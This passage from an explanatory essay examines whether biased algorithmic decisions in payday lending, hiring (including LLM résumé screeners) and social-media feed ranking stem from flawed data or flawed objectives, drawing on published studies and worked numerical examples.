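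To find out whether examiners held everyone to the same standard, the researchers needed to know how profitable the *marginal* applicants were, those whom a lenient examiner would accept and a strict one would refuse. Average profits can mislead, because one group may contain more excellent customers even if the standard is identical. The branches assigned applicants to examiners by rotation, which was effectively random. Foreign-born applicants saw an examiner of the same background, so the researchers compared examiners only within such groups. If a lenient examiner lends to 10 more people out of every 100 than a strict one does, and the company earns £3,340 more from the lenient examiner's applicants, the 10 marginal customers are worth £334 each, which is about what Dobbie and colleagues found overall. They used 45,507 applications to 254 examiners from 2012 to 2014.

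Marginal immigrant applicants brought in £570 more long-run profit than marginal applicants born in Britain, who brought in £197. Marginal older applicants brought in £348 more than younger ones. Examiners therefore held immigrants and older people to a higher standard. Profit did not differ significantly between marginal male and female applicants.

The disparity largely disappeared when the researchers used early default, the measure that affected examiners' bonuses. Marginal immigrants were 2.5 percentage points less likely to default on the first loan than marginal British-born applicants, and marginal older applicants were 14.4 points less likely than younger ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise, and a 14.4-point gap would be large if real. The evidence that examiners were even-handed by this measure is therefore stronger for immigrants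 than for older applicants.

Dobbie and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. An examiner approves an applicant if

b × β × (expected long-run profit) ≥ t

where b is the size of the bonus, t is the examiner's cost of making a loan, and β measures how much of a customer's long-run profit shows up in the early results. An applicant therefore needs an expected profit of at least t ÷ (bβ). If β is half as large for immigrants, an immigrant has to be twice as profitable to get a loan, even if the examiner has no prejudice at all. The researchers found that immigrant and older applicants did default early more often than others with the same predicted long-run profit. They suspect that these customers had less cash to fall back on when an unexpected bill arrived.

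### Training a rule on long-run profit

The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to predict long-run profit and simulated using it to make the lending decisions. They started with applicants whom the most lenient examiners had approved, because the company knew how those loans turned out, and had the model reject the least promising. They could compare the results with those of stricter examiners, who had seen similar applicants.

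The second most lenient fifth of examiners rejected 8.5 percentage points more applicants than the most lenient fifth. The extra rejections reduced profit by £29 per applicant, a worse result than rejecting the same number at random. With the same number of rejections, the model would have raised profit by £38 per applicant, or by £33 without using nationality, age or gender. The examiners did reasonably well at avoiding early default, however, reducing it by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a model trained on early default. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that deciding by predicted long-run profit would have eliminated the bias and earned the company 61% more per marginal applicant, and over 21% more per applicant overall.

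This is a changed-target test, and the objective fails it. The perfect-records test also suggests that the objective was at fault, because the company knew who had defaulted early, and a more accurate list would have led examiners to the same decisions. An algorithm trained on early default, the measure behind the examiners' bonuses, would probably have made the same kind of mistake, since their choices resembled those of a model with that target. However, the study does not show that a real algorithm discriminated.

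### Profit and the borrower's welfare

Long-run profit is a better target than early default for the company, but not necessarily for its customers. Dobbie and colleagues define profit as everything a customer pays in minus everything the company lends out, so each pound of profit is a pound the customer has lost in cash. Customers who took out a loan paid an average of £267 more than they borrowed, nearly as much as the amount of their first loan, and 35% of first loans ended in default.

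That can still be a good bargain. About 27% of applicants wanted money for an emergency, and a loan that saves someone's job may be worth far more than the interest. It can also be a disaster for a borrower who keeps taking out new loans to cover the old ones, and that borrower may be one of the company's most profitable customers. Three invented cases show how far the definitions can diverge:

| Borrower | Early default? | Company's profit | Effect on the borrower |
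|---|---|---|---|
| Priya repairs the van she needs for work and repays on schedule | No | £90 | Better off, because she keeps £400 of earnings |
| Tom falls behind in the third month, catches up, then takes out loan after loan for two years | Yes | £700 | Worse off |
| Rosa repays on time with her rent money, tops up twice, and ends up owing her landlord | No | £350 | Worse off |

A lender that wants to avoid early default would accept Priya and Rosa, while one that wants profit would rank Tom first and Priya last. If the goal is the borrower's welfare, only Priya should get the loan.

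This complicates the finding of bias. Dobbie and colleagues define bias as unequal profit at the margin, the kind of definition that Kasy criticises for ignoring the people affected. Ending the bias would have meant lending to more immigrants and older people at 663% interest. The examiners' stricter standard denied some of them a benefit if the loans help borrowers, but accidentally protected them if the loans do harm.

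Refusing someone a loan doesn't necessarily protect them, because they still need the money. Bakker and colleagues found that groups with lower credit scores were less able to cover unexpected expenses and relied more on payday loans and pawnshops. A creditworthy person who is denied a bank loan because of a thin credit file may therefore end up with a much more expensive lender. The gaps in the bank's data would then have led the borrower to a company whose objective may be a bigger problem than those gaps.

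Correcting the company's files would not show whether its loans help people, because the files record payments but not rent arrears, lost jobs or lost sleep. The company would need to follow up its applicants, including those it refused, because Priya's loan helped her only if it left her better off than she would have been without it. Random assignment of applicants to examiners could provide that comparison. If applicants who saw lenient examiners were later in worse financial health than those who saw strict ones, the loans that only lenient examiners would approve were doing harm, however profitable they were.

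## Hiring

An employer, like a lender, sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. It could train an algorithm on its managers' past hiring decisions, on the ratings hired workers later received, or on which of them were promoted. This choice of target largely determines whether past discrimination carries over to new applicants, and under some conditions the discrimination reverses.

### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

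The best-known failure of a hiring algorithm is a tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous sources who knew the project. In 2014 Amazon began building programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

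By 2015 Amazon had realised that its tool for scoring résumés was not treating men and women alike for software and other technical jobs. It gave lower scores to résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as knowing a programming language, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but could not rule out bias from other terms. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

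A small number of women's résumés would make a model's scores for women less reliable but not consistently lower, so the shortage that people usually blame cannot alone explain why Amazon's tool penalized the word "women's." If 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each, a model that predicts who gets hired would give both sexes the same score. Amazon may have hired a smaller share of its female applicants, or the tool may have scored applicants by how closely they resembled past ones. In the second case, a typical man would match 90% of the résumés and a typical woman 10%, however qualified she was.

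Reuters did not report exactly what the models predicted, but Dastin writes that they learned by "observing patterns in resumes submitted to the company", which suggests that they looked for resemblance to those résumés. Goodman interprets the case this way in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, and argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce.

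If that is right, the objective was at fault. Nobody has suggested that the résumés were inaccurate, so perfect records would have changed nothing. The tool would still have rated people by their likeness to past applicants, many of whom Amazon had presumably turned down, even if it had been trained on equal numbers of résumés from women and men. The case looks like a data problem because that balance might have removed the penalty. If the models instead predicted past hiring decisions, and managers had favoured men, the records would still have been accurate and the target wrong. Dastin's sources blamed the tool's poor recommendations on problems with the data, so those are a separate matter.

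### How the target can reverse past discrimination

It seems obvious that an algorithm trained on a prejudiced manager's decisions will copy the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that this depends on what the algorithm predicts. In their model, X stands for what an application records and U for what only the manager notices, such as how an interview went. R is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and Y is how productive the person would be. The manager hires an applicant, written S = 1, if

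E[Y \| X, U, R] ≥ c + τR

The left side is the manager's best estimate of the applicant's productivity, c is the ordinary standard, and τ is the extra amount the manager demands from the disadvantaged group. The labels are selective because the firm observes Y only for people it hired.

Suppose a developer trains an algorithm to predict the productivity of those workers. Rambachan and Roth prove that the more prejudiced the manager was, the *higher* the algorithm will score the disadvantaged group. For applicants with any given features x,

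E[Y \| X = x, R = 1, S = 1] rises or stays the same as τ rises

while the scores of the other group do not change. They call this bias reversal. To see why it happens, let μ be the average productivity of people with features x from the disadvantaged group, and let U* be the amount that the manager's private information adds to or subtracts from it. The manager hires those for whom U* is at least c + τ − μ. A larger τ excludes the weakest of the people who would otherwise have got in, so the average of the rest goes up.

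The result changes if the developer instead predicts S, the manager's decision, for all applicants, or Y × S, which counts everyone the firm did not hire as having zero productivity. With either target, the disadvantaged group's scores fall or stay the same as the manager's prejudice grows, so the algorithm inherits the bias.

A simple example shows all three. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each of groups A and B. Managers can see it exactly, but applications record only a person's group. Managers hire anyone from A with quality above 0.6, but only people above 0.8 from B. The last column shows what would happen if they raised the threshold for B to 0.9.

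| What the algorithm predicts | Group A, bar at 0.6 | Group B, bar at 0.8 | Group B, bar at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hiring decision | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Performance among those hired | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Performance, counting the unhired as zero | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.095 |
| Performance of all applicants, if the firm knew it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In group A, 40% of applicants are above the bar and their average quality is 0.8, halfway between 0.6 and 1. Counting everyone else as zero gives 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. The same calculation gives the figures for group B.

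The bottom row is what perfect records would show. An algorithm that predicts the hiring decision uses accurate records but has the wrong target. One that counts the unhired as zero uses invented labels for people who never worked at the firm, which is a data fault if the firm wants to know how well people would perform. One that predicts performance among those hired has the right target, but its labels cover only the people managers chose. Managers' prejudice distorts all three predictions, but it favours group B only in the third.

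Reversing the bias does not make the algorithm accurate. Group B's score of 0.9 is further from the truth than group A's 0.8. If the firm let the algorithm replace its managers, it would hire from group B first, expecting an average quality of 0.9 and getting 0.5. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) finds that an algorithm that reverses bias serves a firm better than one that inherits it when the managers who produced the data discriminated little, and worse when they discriminated more.

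Rambachan and Roth note that predicting human decisions is common in hiring. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) points to a practical reason: scores from past human screeners are abundant, although they are only a proxy for an applicant's true quality.

### Where bias reversal breaks down

Bias reversal depends on the manager knowing something useful that the data leave out. If the algorithm had all the same information, managers' use of it in hiring would not distort the average for people with given features, and their prejudice would not affect the scores.

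The prejudice must also be a higher bar. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires a woman only if her interview was below average. If such a manager hired people from group B only when their quality was between 0.3 and 0.5, the algorithm would predict 0.4 for B and 0.8 for A, so it would reproduce the bias even if it were trained to predict performance. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that discrimination based on stereotypes, or on noisier judgements of one group, might also lead to different results.

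Perhaps the most doubtful assumption in practice is that the firm measures performance fairly. If supervisors in the example rate everyone from group B 0.15 below their true quality, the predicted rating for B is 0.75, lower than A's 0.8. Any penalty larger than 0.1 would cancel the reversal.

Employee ratings can be unfair. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2021) examines the ratings of 30,000 management-track employees at a large retail chain. Women received higher performance ratings than men but lower ratings for "potential", by 8.3% according to Somers's summary for MIT Sloan. The lower ratings seem to have been inaccurate, because women went on to outperform men with the same potential rating. Benson and colleagues estimate that differences in potential ratings accounted for 30% to 50% of the gender gap in promotions. A model trained on this chain's potential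 ratings would probably have favoured men, while one trained on its performance ratings might have favoured women.

Even accurate measurements of performance can be a poor guide for hiring. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm whose hostile workplace makes women less productive than they would be elsewhere. An algorithm can learn that women have done worse there, but not how they would do if the firm treated them better.

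The reversal may also disappear if the algorithm can't tell which group people belong to. If groups A and B are the same size, an algorithm that doesn't know an applicant's group gives everyone a score of about 0.83, the average quality of all the people hired. Rambachan and Roth show that the effect can go in either direction when other features partly reveal the group. Removing race or sex from the data could therefore take away an advantage the disadvantaged group would otherwise have.

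Rambachan and Roth tested their theory on police records, not hiring records. They took more than 350,000 searches of pedestrians in New York from 2008 to 2013 and selectively "undid" some of them to simulate officers with different degrees of prejudice against black people. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the algorithms so that those reasons could stand in for U. As the simulated prejudice grew, an algorithm that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer black people in the riskier half, while algorithms with the other two targets placed more. This confirms that the theory works with realistic data. But the researchers created the prejudice with the same kind of rule that the theory assumes, so the simulation isn't evidence that real managers or police officers behave that way.

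### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), a study of a Fortune 500 company, shows that other factors matter besides the choice of target. The company was recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, and received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, and the company hired only about a tenth of the people it interviewed.

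Li and colleagues wanted to predict whether an applicant would be hired *if interviewed*, so they trained their algorithms only on people the firm had interviewed. They chose not to predict recruiters' choices or count everyone without an interview as a failure, because both approaches confuse a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision.

Their standard algorithm selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. A second algorithm also valued what the firm could learn from an interview. It scored each applicant by

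predicted chance + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

where x is the applicant's features, x̄ is the average applicant's, and V adds up how much the features have varied in the training data. The square root is large for people who are unusual in ways that the algorithm has rarely seen. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 0.20 and a square root of 0.02, and another has 0.15 and 0.06. Their scores are about 0.24 and 0.27, so the second applicant gets the interview. As the firm interviews more people like that applicant, V grows and the bonus shrinks. Four times as many interviews with the same mix of people would halve it.

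The researchers trained both algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017. They then simulated the algorithms' choices for 2018 and 2019, updating both algorithms after every 100 applicants. Each algorithm chose as many people as the recruiters had.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
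| Algorithm that also values learning | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13% of all applicants were black or Hispanic. The standard algorithm found far more people the firm would hire, but it cut the black and Hispanic share of interviews by more than half. The algorithm that gave weight to learning did almost as well on hiring and more than doubled that share. It had no instruction to increase diversity, and a version without access to race, ethnicity or gender still chose more black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters.

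### How the hiring yields were estimated

The 10% for recruiters is a simple count, but the other two yields are estimates, because the labels are selective. Li and colleagues used the standard correction, which gives extra weight to similar people who did get an interview:

estimated yield = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

N is the number of people the algorithm chose. The sum covers those the firm interviewed. For each person i, yᵢ is 1 if the firm hired them and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the probability that recruiters would interview someone with their features.

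Suppose an algorithm chooses 40 economics graduates and 60 theatre graduates. Recruiters interviewed 20 of the economics graduates and the firm hired 8, so each interviewee counts as two people. They interviewed only 6 of the theatre graduates and the firm hired 1, so each interviewee counts as ten. The estimated hiring rate for all 100 graduates is (8 × 2 + 1 × 10) ÷ 100, or 26%. Dividing the 9 hires by the 26 interviews would give 35%, because the recruiters interviewed so few theatre graduates.

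This method works only if recruiters had some chance of interviewing every kind of person the algorithm chose, and if they had no useful information that the data lacked. Li and colleagues found that the first condition held. The second is plausible because recruiters never met the applicants and generally saw only standardised information from an online form. Because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, the researchers could also test the second condition by comparing strict and lenient recruiters, as in the British lending study. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, the few applicants whom strict recruiters let through should have done better in interviews than those whom lenient recruiters let through, but they did not.

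A comparison that avoids the weighting supports the same conclusion. The researchers looked only at applicants who had been interviewed and ranked them twice, once by the standard algorithm's scores and once by a model of the recruiters' preferences. The firm hired 17% of those ranked in the top half only by the algorithm, and 7% of those ranked there only by the model of the recruiters. The finding that algorithms could improve this firm's screening is therefore fairly strong, but nobody has tried them in live use, and in the simulation they could learn only from applicants the recruiters had interviewed.

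The implications for fairness are less certain because the algorithms were trained to predict the firm's own hiring decisions. Black and Hispanic people made up under 5% of hires. If interviewers treated them unfairly, both algorithms learned from those decisions, and the standard one may have cut their share of interviews partly for that reason. Li and colleagues say they are testing whether algorithms can improve the firm's decisions by its own standards. They also had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of workers, which matched their algorithms' scores better than they matched the scores of a model that imitated recruiters. But managers' biases could affect those measures too.

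The bonus for learning changes the algorithm's objective to address a shortage of training data on people like some of the applicants. The algorithm still predicts whether the firm would hire the person, but it gives up a little success now to make better predictions later. If the unusual applicants turn out to be weaker, the bonus will fade and so will the gain in diversity.

### Language models as résumé screeners

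Some employers now screen résumés with large language models, the general-purpose programs behind chatbots. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many employers use these models without further training for the task. In that case nobody has chosen a target such as job performance. The employer writes an instruction, and the result depends on the text the model learned from and what its developer rewarded during later training.

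Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to offer telephone interviews to invented applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. They used 24,024 pairs of applicants, identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, approved applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with human employers. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 was also the only model to favour men, while most of the newer ones favoured women.

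Because the résumés were identical, missing or inaccurate information about the applicants cannot explain these gaps. GPT-3.5 may have learned its preference from human-written text, which would be a fault in the training data. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers then overcorrected some models when they trained them further to behave well, which would be a fault in what the developers rewarded. This is plausible, but the researchers compared finished models instead of stages of training, and only one of their models came from 2023.

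The direction of the bias also depends on what the model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model estimated higher salaries for the men, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of the difference came from wording the researchers added to imitate how people describe men and women, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. In some tests, the name, title and pronouns also affected the estimates on their own.

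Models that would interview women slightly more often might also suggest paying them less, though the two studies used different models and different signals of gender. A low salary estimate would be a bad basis for an offer even if it accurately forecast what employers pay women, and in that case correcting the records would not help.

A model that treats names fairly may still fail to recognise a good candidate. Castleman and colleagues created pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. When the difference was a single qualification, GPT-5 chose the better candidate 83% or 90% of the time, depending on which program had written the résumés. Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller model, did so 44% or 50% of the time. With three extra qualifications, GPT-5 was right at least 98% of the time. In most of the errors, the model chose neither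 candidate. The tests defined the better candidate as the one with more of the qualifications in the job advert, so even a perfect score would not show that a model picks people who do the job well.

The clearest evidence of a flawed definition of success is that language models tend to favour résumés they wrote themselves, a bias unrelated to race or sex. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés written by people before chatbots were common. When the models compared the versions, most of them strongly favoured their own over the human original, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

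Correcting applicants' records would not remove this advantage, because both versions describe the same career. The screener rewards a style of writing that has little to do with the job. Xu and colleagues reduced this preference by 17% to 63% by telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or by combining its vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that models that were better at judging competence did not reliably make the same decision when only a résumé's presentation changed.

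## Social-media feeds

Social-media companies have much better records than employers do. They can log every post that a user likes, answers, shares or lingers over, whereas an employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them, and even then its ratings may be unfair. If users still get posts they would rather not see, missing or inaccurate records are unlikely to be the main cause.

### How X ranks posts

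A feed is the list of posts that an app shows each user. To order it, most large platforms use a model that predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways. The company gives each kind of response a weight, adds up the weighted predictions, and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The weights are a large part of the company's definition of success, because they determine how many likes a reply is worth.

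X (Twitter until July 2023) publishes code for its main feed, "For You". According to X, the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A model called Phoenix then predicts the probability of each type of engagement with a post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of these probabilities. X added its working weights to the published code on 13 August 2026. Copying a post's link counts for 40 times as much as a like, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for a Russian security news site.

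JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives more of the weights and counts about sixty predictions. Its author used AI to go through the code. It's a weak source, though its figures for likes and copied links match Antipov's ratio. The table applies four of the weights to two invented posts.

| Predicted response | Weight | A friend's holiday photo | A stranger's political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 4% |
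| Reply | 5 | 1% | 6% |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Report the post | −234 | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| Score | | 0.168 | 0.243 |

This user is five times as likely to like the photo as the insult, but the insult ranks higher because she is more likely to reply to it. The formula gives a furious reply the same weight as a friendly one. If the chance of her reporting the insult doubled to 0.1%, its score would fall to 0.126 and the photo would rank above it. The weights apply to predictions about one user, not to counts of other people's actions, so JOPR rejects the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes.

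X's records are already close to those imagined in the perfect-records test, since its servers record replies as they happen. But X learns how people respond only to posts it has shown them, so its labels are selective. According to JOPR, X can lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. This gives X a chance to learn how people respond to the post, much as a hiring algorithm can learn about unusual applicants by giving them interviews. Even complete records of this kind would only describe behaviour, so the insult would still outrank the photo.

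### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well Twitter's ranking served its users by comparing it with a simple newest-first feed. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets in their personalised feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order.

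The table compares the ratings of tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking with those of the newest tweets. Differences are in standard deviations of the ratings for the newest-first feed.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
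| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Anger was even more prominent in political tweets, where Twitter's ranked feed and the newest-first feed differed by 0.75 in the anger that authors expressed. Anger appeared in 62% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 52% of those in the newest-first feed.

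The last two rows matter most for judging the objective. People liked the engagement feed slightly better overall, so engagement is some evidence of what they want. But they liked its political tweets less. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform when it ranked tweets by engagement, so the ranking was a success by the company's measure.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed with a different target. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and gave each tweet a score of 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They put the ten highest-scoring tweets in a new feed, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, and its readers felt happier.

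Ranking by stated preference reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing tweets from the other political side, and reduced hostility almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Twitter's ranking had shown people somewhat more from their opponents than the newest-first feed did, 16% of political tweets against 11%. Ranking by stated preference removed much of that exposure, and its effect on how readers felt about either side was not significantly different. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the new feed contained far less of it and did not show readers more from their own side.

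These simulations could choose only from about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would be glad to read. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

The audit is good evidence of what the ranking showed people, but weaker evidence of lasting effects, because Milli and colleagues asked for reactions straight after each tweet. They note that a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on how hostile people felt towards the other side, over periods of up to three months. Neither study measures what happens if users learn to write angrier posts because those posts spread further. That would change the newest-first feed as well, so the difference between the two feeds would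 understate the full effect of ranking.

### How the ranking has changed

In April 2023, shortly after the audit, Twitter ranked posts using predictions of ten kinds of engagement. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that a reply was worth 27 retweets or 54 likes. In JOPR's reading of the August 2026 code, a reply is worth ten likes, or 40 if the post is original and its author and the user follow each other. The ratios are only roughly comparable, because the models that make the predictions have changed too. Companies also adjust their weights often. Twitter had already updated its published table once by the time Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* appeared.

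In January 2026 X released a new system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes X's statement that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most of its hand-written rules. X replaced them with a neural network that is based on Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and learns from each user's engagement history. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that this made the code less revealing than it might seem. Earlier versions showed a preference for Musk's own posts, but any such preference would now be inside the trained model. Musk announced two more changes in October, and Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that they make X rely less on likes, reposts and replies.

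The effect sizes that Milli and colleagues measured therefore describe Twitter as it was in early 2023. More recent research suggests that the general problem persists. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, then compared their "For You" feeds with posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers think this happens because people react to what offends them.

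Newer research on nearly 5,000 X users by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, summarised by Nature Asia, suggests that switching on the "For You" feed may move people's political opinions in a conservative direction. The change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. This result concerns political opinions, whereas Guess and colleagues' result concerned hostility between the two sides, so the findings don't directly conflict.

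### A well-meaning platform that misreads its users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows mathematically why even a company that sincerely wants to please its users might not avoid these problems. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

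In their model each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's judgement counts as what the person really wants. A visit has two phases. In the first, the user reads items worth v each on average, and each costs W in time that she could have spent elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that she still wants more, so she can expect 1/(1 − q) worthwhile items. In the second phase she has had enough and gets nothing from further items, but she keeps going for as long as each one appeals to her impulsive side, which happens with probability p. She can expect p/(1 − p) of these unwanted items. On average,

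net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective side decides whether to open the app. If the net value would be negative, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose a visit offers 10 useful items worth 1.5 each, so q is 0.9, and the time spent on each item is worth 1. The useful part of the visit is then worth 10 × (1.5 − 1), or 5. The table shows what happens as the platform picks items that are harder to resist.

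| p | Unwanted extra items | Net value of a visit | Items viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 if she visited | 0, because she stays away |

The platform sees only the last column. As it makes the feed more compulsive, sessions grow from 10 items to 15, which looks like steady improvement, while the value to the user falls from 5 to 0. With nine unwanted items, a visit would last 19 items, but she stops visiting altogether because she can foresee that it would leave her worse off. If she misjudged her own self-control, she might keep visiting and lose 4 each time. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever p is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that produces the most engagement gives the user a net value of exactly zero.

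Longer sessions can also mean that users are getting more value. If the platform had improved its posts so that the user wanted 11 of them instead of 10, with no unwanted extras, a visit would last 11 items and be worth 5.5. A visit with 10 useful items and one unwanted one also lasts 11 items but is worth 4. More data on session length, however accurate, would not distinguish the two cases.

Making a feed less compulsive is not always right either, because the posts that are hardest to resist may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 to 1.7 when p is 0.5. The user then views 11 items instead of 10, and the value of a visit rises from 5 to 6. If v kept rising at the same rate, engagement would become a bad guide to value as p increased further, because users would view more items but get less from each visit. The value of a visit would reach zero at between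 18 and 19 items.

The model shows that good intentions are not enough, but it does not measure how often real feeds go wrong in this way. It assumes that users can predict the average value of a visit, that posts do not get better or worse as they scroll, and that using an app does not change what people want. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could learn which situation they are in by adding even a small amount of other information to their behavioural data.

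### Facebook posts and friend suggestions

If impulsive behaviour misleads algorithms, those that learn from snap decisions should show more of the biases that come with deciding quickly. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this idea by examining prejudice, which tends to be stronger when people choose quickly.

In a laboratory experiment, 981 people chose films from strangers' recommendations. The researchers attached names at random to suggest each stranger's race and sex. They gave some participants 15 minutes and told them this was plenty, and gave others five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone like themselves, compared with 1.4 points for the others. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked such recommendations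 2.7 places higher than others, and one trained on the slower choices ranked them about one place higher. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant favouritism in either group's choices. The algorithms trained on those choices still favoured people like the participants, again more strongly for rushed choices.

The researchers then studied two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and people say they think more carefully about whom to add. In video calls, 662 American users shared their screens, looked at the first 60 posts in their News Feed, and rated how much they wanted to see each one that came from a person. Research staff recorded each poster's apparent race. A similar exercise with friend suggestions included 436 of the users.

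News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by other friends. The researchers found no such gap in friend suggestions, and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places. The result for posts was similar among 200 users in India, where Hindus' and Muslims' feeds ranked posts by friends of their own religion 1.11 places higher. The gap in friend suggestions in India was also close to zero, but the estimate was much less precise.

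The users' ratings of posts showed no clear preference for their own group. Among 104 Americans whose recent activity the researchers also recorded, posts from people of the user's own race made up 44.7% of the ten that users said they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to.

This is fairly strong evidence that News Feed departs from stated preferences in a consistent direction, but weaker evidence that hasty behaviour is the reason. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two Facebook algorithms differ in other ways, and that outsiders do not know exactly how either works. For friend suggestions, the researchers asked how familiar each person was rather than how much the user wanted them as a friend, so the two comparisons don't hold quite the same thing constant. The laboratory experiment isolates haste better, but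 its algorithm was much simpler than Facebook's.

Ranking Facebook posts by what people say they want would reduce the advantage of their own racial or religious group, whereas Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets that way increased the advantage of people's own political side. They suggest that people may be loyal to that side on reflection as well as by reflex, so asking them to think carefully would not remove the loyalty.

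### Bad data about preferences, or a bad objective?

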